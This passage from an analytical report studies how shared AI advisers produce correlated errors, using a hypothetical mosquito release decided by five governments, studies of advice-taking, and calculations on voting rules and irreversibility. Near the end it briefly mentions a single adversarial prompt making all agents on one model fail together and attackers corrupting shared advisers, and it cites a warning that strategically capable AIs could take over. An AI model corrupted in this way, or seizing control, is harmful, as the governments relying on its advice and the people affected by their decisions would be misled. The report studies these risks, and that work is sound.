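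Average correlations can also understate how often all models are wrong on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions from a mixed set and on 6 of 200 harder ones, or about 3% in each case. The rates it predicted from the average correlation between pairs, using the same kind of formula as the earlier tables, were far too low, even with only one model from each company. The paper cautions that the size of the gap is uncertain because all the models were wrong on so few questions.

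For the five governments, this means the earlier tables probably understate the danger when errors are partly shared. Suppose five advisers each miss 15.9% of harmful releases, 3% of harmful releases fool all of them, and their errors on the rest are independent. Any two advisers would seem only moderately alike, with a ρ of about 0.32. The table compares the actual risks with those the formula predicts from that correlation (calculated here).

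| | Formula with ρ = 0.32 | A few releases fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| All five approve a harmful release | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| At least one approves it | 47% | 52% |

Requiring unanimity is six times as dangerous as the formula implies, and the any-one-can-act rule is also slightly more dangerous than it implies. Most of the correlation comes from a few releases that every adviser gets wrong, so it does little to reduce scattered mistakes on the other releases.

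*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a similar pattern. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, when less than one such item would be expected in the whole test if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges found a contradiction that was not there. If models shared a similar bias about safety, it would delay good releases if they tended to report hazards that don't exist, or allow bad ones if they tended to overlook real hazards.

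Majority voting may not help much even when at least one model answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, though giving weak models equal votes could also have lowered the majority's score below the best model's.

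Some joint failures may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the correct one. Such cases probably make up a larger share of joint failures as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors while the mistakes in the key remain.

### Estimates, choices and approaches

Multiple-choice tests differ from the advice a government would want, such as an estimate of the damage or a plan to avoid it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines Fermi estimates, rough answers to questions about quantities. When several copies of a small model answered the same question under the same conditions, their answers scattered almost independently around the model's average. But different models' average errors tended to be in the same direction on the same question, with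 correlations between about 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the comparison. Averaging the answers would remove the scatter but not the errors the models share. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong official answer, but removing them made little difference. Errors in forecasts may be as strongly correlated, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three companies.

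These results are closer to the model of the mosquito decision than multiple-choice scores are, because each answer is a number that can be too high or too low. They suggest the rows for correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 in the earlier table are the most relevant.

Models also favour the same options when no answer is wrong. In the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, described earlier, two different models gave the same answer 36% of the time when nothing depended on the answer, compared with 14% for two people. Models were also worse than people at giving different answers when promised a reward for doing so, although only the people could earn real money. Using two different models instead of two copies of one helped them give different answers, but telling the different models to answer as people of various ages and occupations did not help further.

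It helped less in the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. On the first day, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same one of twenty carriers, and splitting the shippers among the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the market became. The agents saw the same prices and ratings, so the carrier they all favoured may simply have been a good choice. If the models agreed on a mosquito design, the governments would also find it hard to tell whether it was a good choice or a shared error.

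What people do with AI advice can vary more than the advice itself. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 machine-learning competitions between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in wording, such as variable names and the way they loaded data. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a random seed, an arbitrary starting number, used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. But the programs' overall approaches did not become significantly more alike over time, although contests with more signs of AI use had somewhat more similar approaches on one of two measures.

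Burtch suggests that people decide the things they care about and leave the rest to the AI, and that only the parts they leave become uniform. Programmers in a competition also have a strong incentive to be different and quick feedback from their scores, whereas governments assessing a release have neither. If Burtch is right, a government that listed the hazards itself and asked a model about each would keep more independence than one that asked only whether the mosquito was safe. The second government would be leaving the choice of hazards to the model, and every government that did this could end up with the same incomplete list.

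### A procedure for an evaluator

Jo and colleagues recommend giving reasons for the choice of questions, models and null models, repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices, and investigating any differences in the results. An evaluator could use the following procedure to test whether the five governments' advisers are independent. The details specific to the mosquito case do not come from their work.

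1. **Choose the questions.** They should resemble the real decision and range from easy to hard. The evaluator should include enough known hazards, because false assurances of safety are the errors that cause wrong releases, and check the answer key. The order of the options should vary between runs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that it depended mostly on one small model. Using the same random seed or sample questions throughout a test can also make errors look connected.

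2. **Count joint failures directly.** Before using any null model, the evaluator should report how often all the advisers, most of them, and at least one of them call a known hazard safe. These are the wrong-action rates under unanimity, majority rule and the any-one-can-act rule. The same counts for harmless cases that advisers call dangerous give the rates of wrong delay.

3. **Choose several null models.** One could allow only for accuracy, another for difficulty as well, and a third for strength in particular subjects. The evaluator should say in advance why each of these is an acceptable reason for models to agree. In the two-model example above, a fair report would give both the 0.21 and the zero.

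4. **Choose the population of models.** It should include the advisers that the governments would really use and many others from different makers, with different training. The evaluator should then repeat the analysis with some groups of models removed, since a result that appears only in a varied population may be one that a uniform population was hiding.

5. **Report how the answer changes.** If the advisers look alike under every reasonable choice, the governments should treat them as one adviser. If the result depends on the choices, the evaluator should look for the reason, for example by checking whether models that fail together share a maker or a weak subject.

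The test needs many cases to find rare joint failures. If all the advisers miss the same 3% of hazards, an evaluator needs about 100 known hazards to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these shared failures (calculated here).

The first step of this procedure is hard to apply to risk questions without known answers. The evaluator can still measure how often advisers agree, but can't tell whether the answers they agree on are right. Expert opinion is an imperfect substitute for an answer key. Kim and colleagues used human ratings this way for the résumés, and acknowledged that such ratings are subjective. If the experts and most of the models overlook the same hazard, the test will count those models as right and the one model that noticed the hazard as wrong.

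Known hazards may appear in the models' training data, so unpublished experiments would be a better source of questions. The evaluator could ask each model to predict the results of a series of caged mosquito trials, then compare the models' errors when the results arrive. The governments would still have to assume that models that made different mistakes about the caged trials would also make different mistakes about an open ecosystem, where a shared mistake would do the most harm.

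## Estimate how far advice shapes its users' judgments

An evaluator might find that every available model misses the same hazard, but this shared error would matter little if governments ignored the models. Most of the earlier calculations assumed that governments either judge alone or adopt the adviser's estimate unchanged. Real users usually combine the adviser's estimate with their own judgment.

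### A model of partial reliance

Suppose each government has its own estimate of what the mosquito release is worth, and then hears the adviser's. It puts weight w on the advice and 1 − w on its own estimate. If a is the adviser's error and bᵢ is the error in government i's own estimate, the error in its final estimate is

eᵢ = w·a + (1 − w)·bᵢ

Let all these errors be independent with mean 0. The governments' own errors have standard deviation 1, and the adviser's have standard deviation σ. The variances of independent errors add up, and two governments' final errors have only the adviser's part in common, so

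variance = w²σ² + (1 − w)²

correlation between two governments = w²σ² / (w²σ² + (1 − w)²)

If the adviser is as accurate as a government (σ = 1) and w is 0.5, the variance is ¼ + ¼ = ½, half of what it was, and the correlation is ¼ ÷ ½ = 0.5. The table gives the resulting risks for five governments and a release worth −1. All the figures are this report's own calculations, which average over the adviser's error as before.

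| Weight on advice (w) | Correlation | Each government errs | At least one errs | A majority errs | All five err |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 10.3% | 39.6% | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.9% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 10.3% | 17.8% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

With equal weights, the chance that someone wrongly releases a mosquito falls from 57.8% to about 24%. Most of this improvement comes from better judgment. If each government had averaged its estimate with that of its own equally good, independent adviser, the chance would have been 33.6%, so sharing one adviser accounts for only the last 9 or so points. Under unanimity, sharing an adviser raises the chance that all five governments are wrong from about 0.0003% to 0.4%.

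The majority column shows a small version of the monoculture paradox. Moving from no advice to equal weights halves each government's chance of error but makes the majority wrong slightly more often. Each government's own estimate is most accurate when it gives the advice a weight of 0.5, but a majority vote is most accurate when every government uses a weight of about 0.22, which makes the adviser count for little more than a sixth opinion.

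Under the any-one-can-act rule, complete reliance on the adviser causes the fewest wrong releases, but it is not the best choice once wrong delays count too. The chance of wrongly holding back a release worth +1 under that rule equals the figure in the last column. The chances of a wrong release and a wrong delay add up to 24.5% at a weight of 0.5, 22.4% at 0.75 and 31.7% at 1. If both mistakes matter equally, governments should rely heavily on the adviser but keep some judgment of their own.

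An average weight can hide large differences between users. If three governments copy the adviser and two ignore it, the average weight is 0.6, but the group has three independent judgments. The chance that at least one is wrong is then 40.4%, much higher than if all five gave the advice a weight of 0.5. A survey finding that governments follow AI advice "about half the time" would therefore leave the risk quite uncertain.

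### Human judgments are correlated too

The 57.8% figure is based on the idealized assumption that five governments without an adviser would make independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites Mannes and colleagues (2014) for a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

If the governments' own errors have a correlation c, the correlation between their final estimates becomes

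(w²σ² + (1 − w)²c) / (w²σ² + (1 − w)²)

With c = 0.2, equal weights and an equally accurate adviser, this is 0.6. The chance that at least one government wrongly acts falls from 51.1% without the adviser to 22.0% with it, while the chance that all five do so rises from 0.2% to 0.7% (calculated here). The increase under unanimity is less than fourfold, compared with about 37-fold when the governments' own errors were independent. Comparing shared AI advice with perfectly independent people therefore overstates the danger it poses under a unanimity rule.

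The formula still assumes that the adviser's errors are unrelated to the governments' own. A model trained on human writing may share the governments' mistakes, and averaging its estimate with theirs would then improve accuracy less.

### How far people move towards AI advice

Psychologists measure reliance on advice by asking people for a judgment, giving them advice, and asking again. In many such studies, people give their own first judgment more weight than its accuracy deserves, which is called egocentric discounting.

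Some recent experiments with AI advice suggest that people give it very little weight. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave 400 people a recommendation on how to invest a pension. For each extra point of initial distance from the recommendation, participants ended about 0.925 points further from it, which can be read as a weight of about 0.075 on the advice. Changing the model or adding a written rationale made no detectable difference. At that weight, shared advice would produce a correlation between users of less than 0.01.

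People can like an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave.

Advice had much more influence in other experiments. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a city manager making forecasts about municipal tasks. When participants received advice from two AIs, one described as the organization's and one as their own, they gave their initial forecast only about a third of the weight. If everyone had the same two AIs and the AIs made the same errors, the two-thirds weight on advice would produce a correlation of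 0.8 in the model above.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how talking to an AI affects people's decisions in 30 tasks, which ranged from stock-market forecasts to sharing money with a stranger. The 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, and some of them then discussed the decision with an AI before making it. The AI was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to side with the user, and it gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who talked to the AI than among those who didn't. The study did not find that people deferred to the AI on facts but not on how to use their own money. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the conversations to widen the gap.

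These results suggest that even a sycophantic adviser carries some risk of monoculture. It would tell a cautious government to wait and an eager one to go ahead, but it could still bring the two closer together. Some of that convergence is good, since participants also became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a right answer. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did, so officials might give advice more weight as they get used to asking for it.

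### Advice from several AIs at once

A careful government might ask several models and look for agreement. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use such a panel in *More Isn't Always Better*. Their 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, each judged 50 cases, deciding whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet the other person again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70% of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

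Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. Accuracy was also higher with three AIs than with one on the dating task, but did not differ significantly when participants predicted reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

The panel's level of agreement mattered more than its size. The table shows how often participants who disagreed with the majority of a five-AI panel switched to the majority's answer.

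| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them was often sensible, but they were also very persuasive when they were wrong. On the income task, participants who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when three AIs unanimously contradicted them, compared with 60% when one of the three dissented. A three-to-two split among five AIs lowered participants' confidence without improving their accuracy.

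Tsuchiya and Baba attribute part of this to pressure to conform, as when people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. The evidence for social pressure, rather than simple vote counting, is fairly weak. Participants reported little pressure on average. Three of the 18 correlations between switching and either felt pressure or the AIs' perceived intelligence were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. In a second study, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor reliance on average.

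The five governments therefore probably would not give advice a constant weight. The experiment used AIs chosen to disagree with one another on individual cases. Frontier models whose errors overlap would be unanimous more often, including when they are wrong, and users would then give their advice the most weight. A government that consulted three such models as a safeguard could be more confident in a shared mistake than if it had consulted only one.

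### Have forecasters absorbed the models' errors?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, examines every step from shared errors in models to errors in human judgment. It uses questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

The first study asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that had been settled between 2019 and 2025. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The average error correlation of 0.77 mentioned earlier hardly changed, at 0.78, without the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the standard formula, three forecasters with this correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones. (The paper gives 1.3.)

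This correlation probably overstates how many biases the models share. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so an unpredictable outcome gives every forecaster a similar error. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses, and their probabilities vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They share no bias, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86 (calculated here). The comparison with the 0.1 to 0.3 reported for people is therefore fair only if the human figure comes from similar questions.

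The second study tested whether the models had influenced people. It compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, with its first after 1 February 2023, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but it had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts generally do when news arrives. After correcting for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%), which was not significantly different from zero.

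The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. A more serious problem is that the later forecasts came only a few months after ChatGPT's launch, before any of the three models in the study existed. Forecasters could have picked up similar errors from the first ChatGPT, but the test provides little evidence about how they use AI now.

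The third study compared the topics on which people and models were too optimistic. Across five topics, the correlation between human and model bias was 0.87 for questions settled before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 for those settled after it. If people had been copying the models, their biases should have grown more alike. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data, and worries that they will now confirm those biases instead of challenging them. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the change was not statistically significant. Leaving out technology, which had 16 early questions, lowers the earlier correlation from 0.87 to 0.55 (calculated for this report).

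Spiro describes the monoculture as "built but not yet activated", because the models share errors but people have not detectably adopted them. In the model of partial reliance, the advisers' errors overlap heavily but w is close to zero. One would expect w to be low on Metaculus, because its forecasters practise and see their results, and their combined forecast was far more accurate than any of the three models. The site also reports a median, which a few people copying an AI would barely change. A small group of officials facing an unfamiliar decision has none of these protections.

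### What leaders have asked

Several heads of government have consulted AI models, but the public record shows much more about what they asked than about how far they followed the answers. Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said in August 2025 that he used such tools quite often, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes him as asking what others have done and "should we think the complete opposite?" Someone who asks a model for objections may judge more independently than someone who asks it what to do.

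The most consequential case involves Donald Trump. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a report in Time that Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in December 2025. One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok reportedly answered that many would celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

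One government could take this step alone, and its leader had asked an AI about the consequences beforehand. But no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats and may have decided before he asked. The episode does suggest how people could come to give an AI's advice more weight, since one prediction that seems to come true may impress the person who asked, even though it is weak evidence of the adviser's accuracy.

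South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. Na Kyung-won, an opposition politician, then asked Gemini too and got an answer warning that one justification for their attendance could threaten the agencies' neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable reply (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Lee and Na had each found support for opposite positions from the same adviser. If leaders ask mainly for arguments for what they already think, a shared adviser may leave their judgments almost as far apart as before.

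Leaders can also receive AI advice through their staff. Han reports that a summary accompanying an amendment to an American defence bill accidentally included text generated by Claude. In Britain, a train passenger photographed an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT on a speech. The government replied that the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft, according to New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026). That case concerns wording, not policy, but a leader who never uses a chatbot could still rely on one through briefing papers.

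These leaders used at least three different companies' models, and none of the reports shows several governments asking about the same decision. The reports cover only uses that someone disclosed, leaked or photographed. Trump replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," when reporters asked how he used AI.

Secrecy about AI use makes it harder for human advisers to correct an AI's mistakes. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an adviser can predict what the AI will recommend but may not know whether the decision-maker will consult it. Suppose the decision-maker gives equal weight to the adviser, the AI and her own prior view, and the adviser knows the AI's estimate is 10 points too high. If she always consults the AI, the adviser can cancel its error by lowering their own estimate by 10 points. If she consults it half the time, the best correction is only about 3 points (calculated here from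 their formula), and some error remains whether or not she consults it. A chief scientist who knew that a minister had asked an AI about the mosquitoes could address its mistake directly.

Two senior Democrats in Congress have asked the White House to preserve its exchanges with chatbots and explain how the president uses chatbots. Such records would show the questions and answers, but not how far the answers changed anyone's mind. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, sees no simple way to monitor whether a leader remains in control, and puts more trust in institutions that hold the leader to account. Those institutions could ask leaders to write down their own judgment before consulting the model, as the advice experiments do with their participants. Investigators could then compare that judgment with the final decision. Each government would also have at least one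 estimate that the shared adviser had not yet influenced.

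## Apply the models to irreversible decisions that affect everyone

A leader who has written down an independent judgment and compared it with the adviser's still has to decide how sure to be before acting. In most of the calculations so far, a government releases its mosquito whenever its estimate is above zero. That makes sense only if a wrong release and a wrong delay are equally bad, and when nobody can undo a release they usually aren't. A government that wrongly holds back can change its mind next year. (Figures in this section are calculated here unless the text names a source.)

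Irreversibility also affects who decides. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, examines steps so cheap that one country could impose them on all the others, such as spraying reflective particles to cool the planet. The country that wants the most of such a step gets its way, unless the others can undo it for free, in which case no outcome is settled. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when steps are reversible, the only damage may be the money wasted on undoing one another's work.

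### How sure a government should be

Let p be the probability that a release is good, A the cost of a wrong action and D the cost of a wrong delay. Releasing now risks a loss of A with probability 1 − p, and waiting risks a loss of D with probability p. Releasing is the better choice only if

p > A / (A + D)

Suppose a good release would bring benefits worth 1, spread evenly over twenty years, and a bad one would do harm worth 1. If a wrong delay were permanent, it would lose all the benefits, so both mistakes would be equally bad and the threshold would be 50%. If two years of field study would show whether the release is good, a wrong delay would lose only two years of benefits, worth 0.1, and the threshold would be 1 / 1.1, or 91%. The decision to wait can be reversed, but the malaria deaths in those two years can't, so they belong in D.

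If good releases (+1) and bad ones (−1) are equally likely beforehand, and an unbiased adviser's errors have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of S puts the odds that a release is good at e^(2S) to 1. Being 91% sure means odds of 10 to 1, which requires an estimate above 1.15. With one shared adviser, raising the threshold from 0 to 1.15 lowers the chance of approving a bad release from 15.9% to 1.6%. It also raises the chance of delaying a good one from 15.9% to 56%, but these delays would last only two years.

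The governments may know only whether each of them approves. An approval from an independent government that is right 84.1% of the time multiplies the odds that the release is good by 5.3, and a refusal divides them by 5.3. Three approvals and two refusals give odds of 5.3 to 1, which is not enough. Four approvals and one refusal give about 149 to 1, so the group should require four votes out of five. If all five repeat one adviser's answer, a unanimous vote gives only 5.3 to 1, and no number of votes can justify a release. The governments would have to ask the adviser how favourable its estimate is, or find new evidence.

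Weitzman also arrives at a supermajority, but the countries in his model make no errors and differ only in what they want. Suppose each opponent would lose λ if the step happened, and each supporter would lose 1 − λ if it didn't. The step then reduces the total loss only if the supporters' share of the vote is above λ. He proposes treating too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little, which makes λ three-quarters. Raising the level would take three-quarters of the votes, and lowering it would take a quarter. He concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive, because countries have rarely let an international vote bind them. His rule can still work if countries share an AI adviser and their votes express real differences of interest, but not if every country asks the same AI what its interests are.

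### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term quasi-option value for the expected gain from delaying an irreversible decision to learn more. Suppose a release has a 70% chance of being good, a good release is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and a two-year delay reduces these values by 10%. Releasing now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the governments wait two years, learn the truth and release only a good mosquito, they can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the quasi-option value is 0.63 − 0.4 = 0.23. If they learn nothing in the two years and release it anyway, they can expect only 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

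The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also makes the point that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance. The governments therefore need a source of new information, such as trials with caged mosquitoes. Asking the same model the same question again provides no new information, and more data of the same kind can't reveal a danger that is missing from all of it.

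Evidence on how much this matters in practice is thin. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about the forests' value. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year seemed to matter much more. The implied cost of giving up that chance was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvements.

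Waiting can also do permanent damage. *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, an article on environmental law and risk regulation, recommends paying for an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later, but warns that sometimes every choice risks such harm. In the OECD's example, postponing climate policy avoids unrecoverable spending, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime.

In the mosquito case, suppose there is a 30% chance that malaria changes during the two years in a way that makes the release useless. The loss from a wrong delay rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37, and the threshold falls from 91% to 73%. If waiting were certain to close the option, the threshold would return to 50%. So a government that calls for caution because a step is irreversible should also consider what waiting would make impossible.

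### Ten versions of the same adviser

If the governments keep consulting one adviser about a release worth −1, and its error about that release is fixed, the chance that it wrongly approves the release stays at 15.9% however often they ask. But developers replace their models, and each new version's error may be a new draw from the distribution of errors. If ten successive versions err independently, the chance that at least one wrongly approves the release is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or about 82%, the same as for ten governments that each judge the release once, independently.

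If one version of a model advises against an irreversible decision, people can still ask the next version, but they can't undo the decision once someone acts on an approval. Successive versions from one developer probably share many errors, which lowers the risk that at least one of them will wrongly approve.

| Error correlation between versions | Chance that at least one of ten wrongly approves |
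|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 37% |
| 1 | 16% |

If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one of the ten wrongly approves is still about 50% even when each version's errors are a tenth smaller than the last's, because the early versions account for most of the risk.

With a shared adviser, every government receives the new draw at the same time, so the 82% applies whether action requires unanimity or any one government can act. If five governments instead made independent judgments in each of ten rounds, the chance that all five would wrongly approve in the same round would be only about 0.1%. That figure would rise to 38% if each approval stayed in force while the others reconsidered, so approvals ought to expire. If any one government could act, those fifty judgments would almost certainly include a wrong approval. Sharing an adviser still reduces the risk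 in that case, but repeated updates remove much of the benefit.

The governments could require approval from two versions in a row. If the versions err independently, this lowers the chance of a wrong release over ten versions from 82% to 18%. A release worth +1 would wait for 2.6 versions on average instead of 1.2. A government could get around the rule by rewording its question until the answer changed, so the group would need to settle the wording in advance.

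### The case for trusted advisers

Some writers hope that shared advice will prevent irreversible mistakes. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* focuses mainly on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors and progress accelerates out of control. For the argument to hold, people must trust AI advisers, the advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding the truth, and different advisers and their users must share enough of those methods to trust one another's reasoning. If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, such advisers would warn everyone against it, and humanity could act together on the warning.

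The coordination depends on people knowing what others have heard. In one of Goldhaber's scenarios, members of the public realize that almost everyone has access to similarly good advice and will reach similar conclusions, and a large majority opposes the race. In another, every government understands the strategic situation and knows that its rivals do too. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build an adviser to give an answer chosen in advance, because that would destroy the trust the plan depends on.

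Wei Dai makes a related argument in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a February 2026 post. AIs with good enough strategic judgment may realize they are not yet competent to build their successors safely, and could help persuade people to pause. Dai prefers this to AIs refusing the work on their own, since companies could fairly easily train a refusal away. The plan suits someone who trusts AIs of roughly human ability but not the more powerful ones that would follow. Dai warns that if the first AIs were not trustworthy, better strategic judgment would help them take over. One commenter objects that many people already understand the danger and lack only the power to coordinate the world.

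Goldhaber concedes that advisers may flatter their users and entrench what each already believes, and that nobody may be able to check whether their advice is wise. Goldhaber also concedes that developers have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks, and that many groups will falsely claim to offer truthful AI. Relying on advisers could slowly disempower their users, and trustworthy ones may take too long to build. Goldhaber's follow-up post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that groups using different models may split, with some listening to cautious advisers while others race ahead.

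### The worry about agreement everywhere

The opposite worry is that tools meant to improve people's reasoning will make their errors more alike in every field at once. Such tools are easy to copy, so a few providers could serve everyone, and competing products may run on the same few models. Newspapers, universities and ministries could remain separate organizations while their judgments increasingly came from the same source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes this as a crowd of independent minds shrinking to a handful of correlated model outputs.

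The loss would be greatest for institutions that use disagreement to find mistakes. On the social network X, for example, a correction appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. If all the raters had asked the same AI, their agreement would be much weaker evidence for the correction. Relying only on the best sources can cause a similar loss, because an excluded source may be the one that would have revealed a mistake.

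The two positions make different assumptions about who can act. Goldhaber's fits the any-one-can-act rule, where a warning that reaches everyone stops the lone optimist from acting. Under that rule, a shared adviser can be too optimistic by up to 1.2 standard deviations before it does worse than independent governments, the break-even point calculated earlier for a release worth −1. The worry about correlation fits majority rule and unanimity, where dissenters can stop a mistake. Under those rules even a cautious shared adviser may do harm, because it would have to be too pessimistic by about 0.9 standard deviations under majority rule and 2.7 under unanimity to cause as few wrong releases as independent governments.

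Goldhaber's rule seems right for AI development, since one company or country can carry on alone. Deciding whether to keep trusting the adviser is different, because people who did not get their opinion from it have to notice that it is wrong and persuade the others. The hopeful position therefore depends on some of the independence that widespread use of the advisers would erode.

### Rivals instead of partners

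The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that every actor wants the common good, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models rivals racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. A simplified version shows the main result. Suppose the first country to deploy a technology wins a prize worth 1, and deployment has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses 100. If a rival is about to deploy anyway, going first is worth 1 − 10 = −9 and letting the rival go first is worth −10. The expected loss from the disaster is the same either way, so only the prize affects the choice. Each country therefore races, although both would be better off if neither did.

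Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational actors deploy at an expected loss, and shows that a worse disaster makes the region larger. On this view, neither a shared adviser that convinced both countries of the danger nor a smaller disaster that served as a warning would stop them from deploying. Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making whoever deploys unsafely liable for the damage or by sharing the prize.

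The best choice depends on whether the rival is certain to race. In this example, if the rival pauses, racing is worth −9 and pausing is worth 0. If both race and each has an even chance of the prize, racing is worth −9.5. A country should then pause if it sees more than about a 5% chance that its rival will pause too. If the expected loss from disaster were 2 instead of 10, that threshold would be about 33%. So when a pause is possible, a worse disaster makes the pause easier to sustain. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first, but replies that it describes the situation before a race begins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that self-interest can lead both states to pause if they fear catastrophe more than losing to the other.

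Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating, but each would rather hunt alone than try to cooperate with someone who doesn't. A trusted shared adviser could help here by giving each country a reason to expect the other to pause, a benefit that the unilateralist's curse leaves out. If the prize were worth 15, though, racing against a paused rival would be worth +5. Each country would then race whatever the other did, and each would expect −2.5 instead of the 0 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which better information alone can't solve.

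In either game, it also matters whom the adviser serves. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a scenario in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. The minister does best by accelerating while the rival limits them. Grok 4.1 Fast answered "accelerate" and Claude Opus 4.5 answered "limit". If the minister followed Claude and the rival followed Grok, the minister would get the outcome that the scenario ranks as by far the worst. If both sides followed the same model, they would make the same choice, but with Grok that choice would be an arms race. One scenario is little evidence of how the two models advise in general.

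### A bias with one source

An unbiased adviser is wrong equally often in both directions, but a developer or an attacker can bias it for everyone who uses it. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a single adversarial prompt can make all the agents built on one model fail together, and their agreement then looks like reliability.

The decision rule also determines whether sharing an adviser makes an attack more dangerous. Suppose an attacker wants an unsafe release and has a 5% chance of corrupting any given adviser. If any one of five governments can act, the attacker has a 22.6% chance of corrupting at least one of five separate advisers, compared with 5% for a shared adviser. If the governments must be unanimous, the attacker has about a one in three million chance of corrupting all five separate advisers, but still a 5% chance of corrupting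 a shared one. The pattern reverses for an attacker who wants to block a good release. A shared adviser is also a more valuable target. When any one government can act, sharing stops being safer against an unsafe release if the shared adviser is more than about 4.5 times as likely to be corrupted as each separate adviser.
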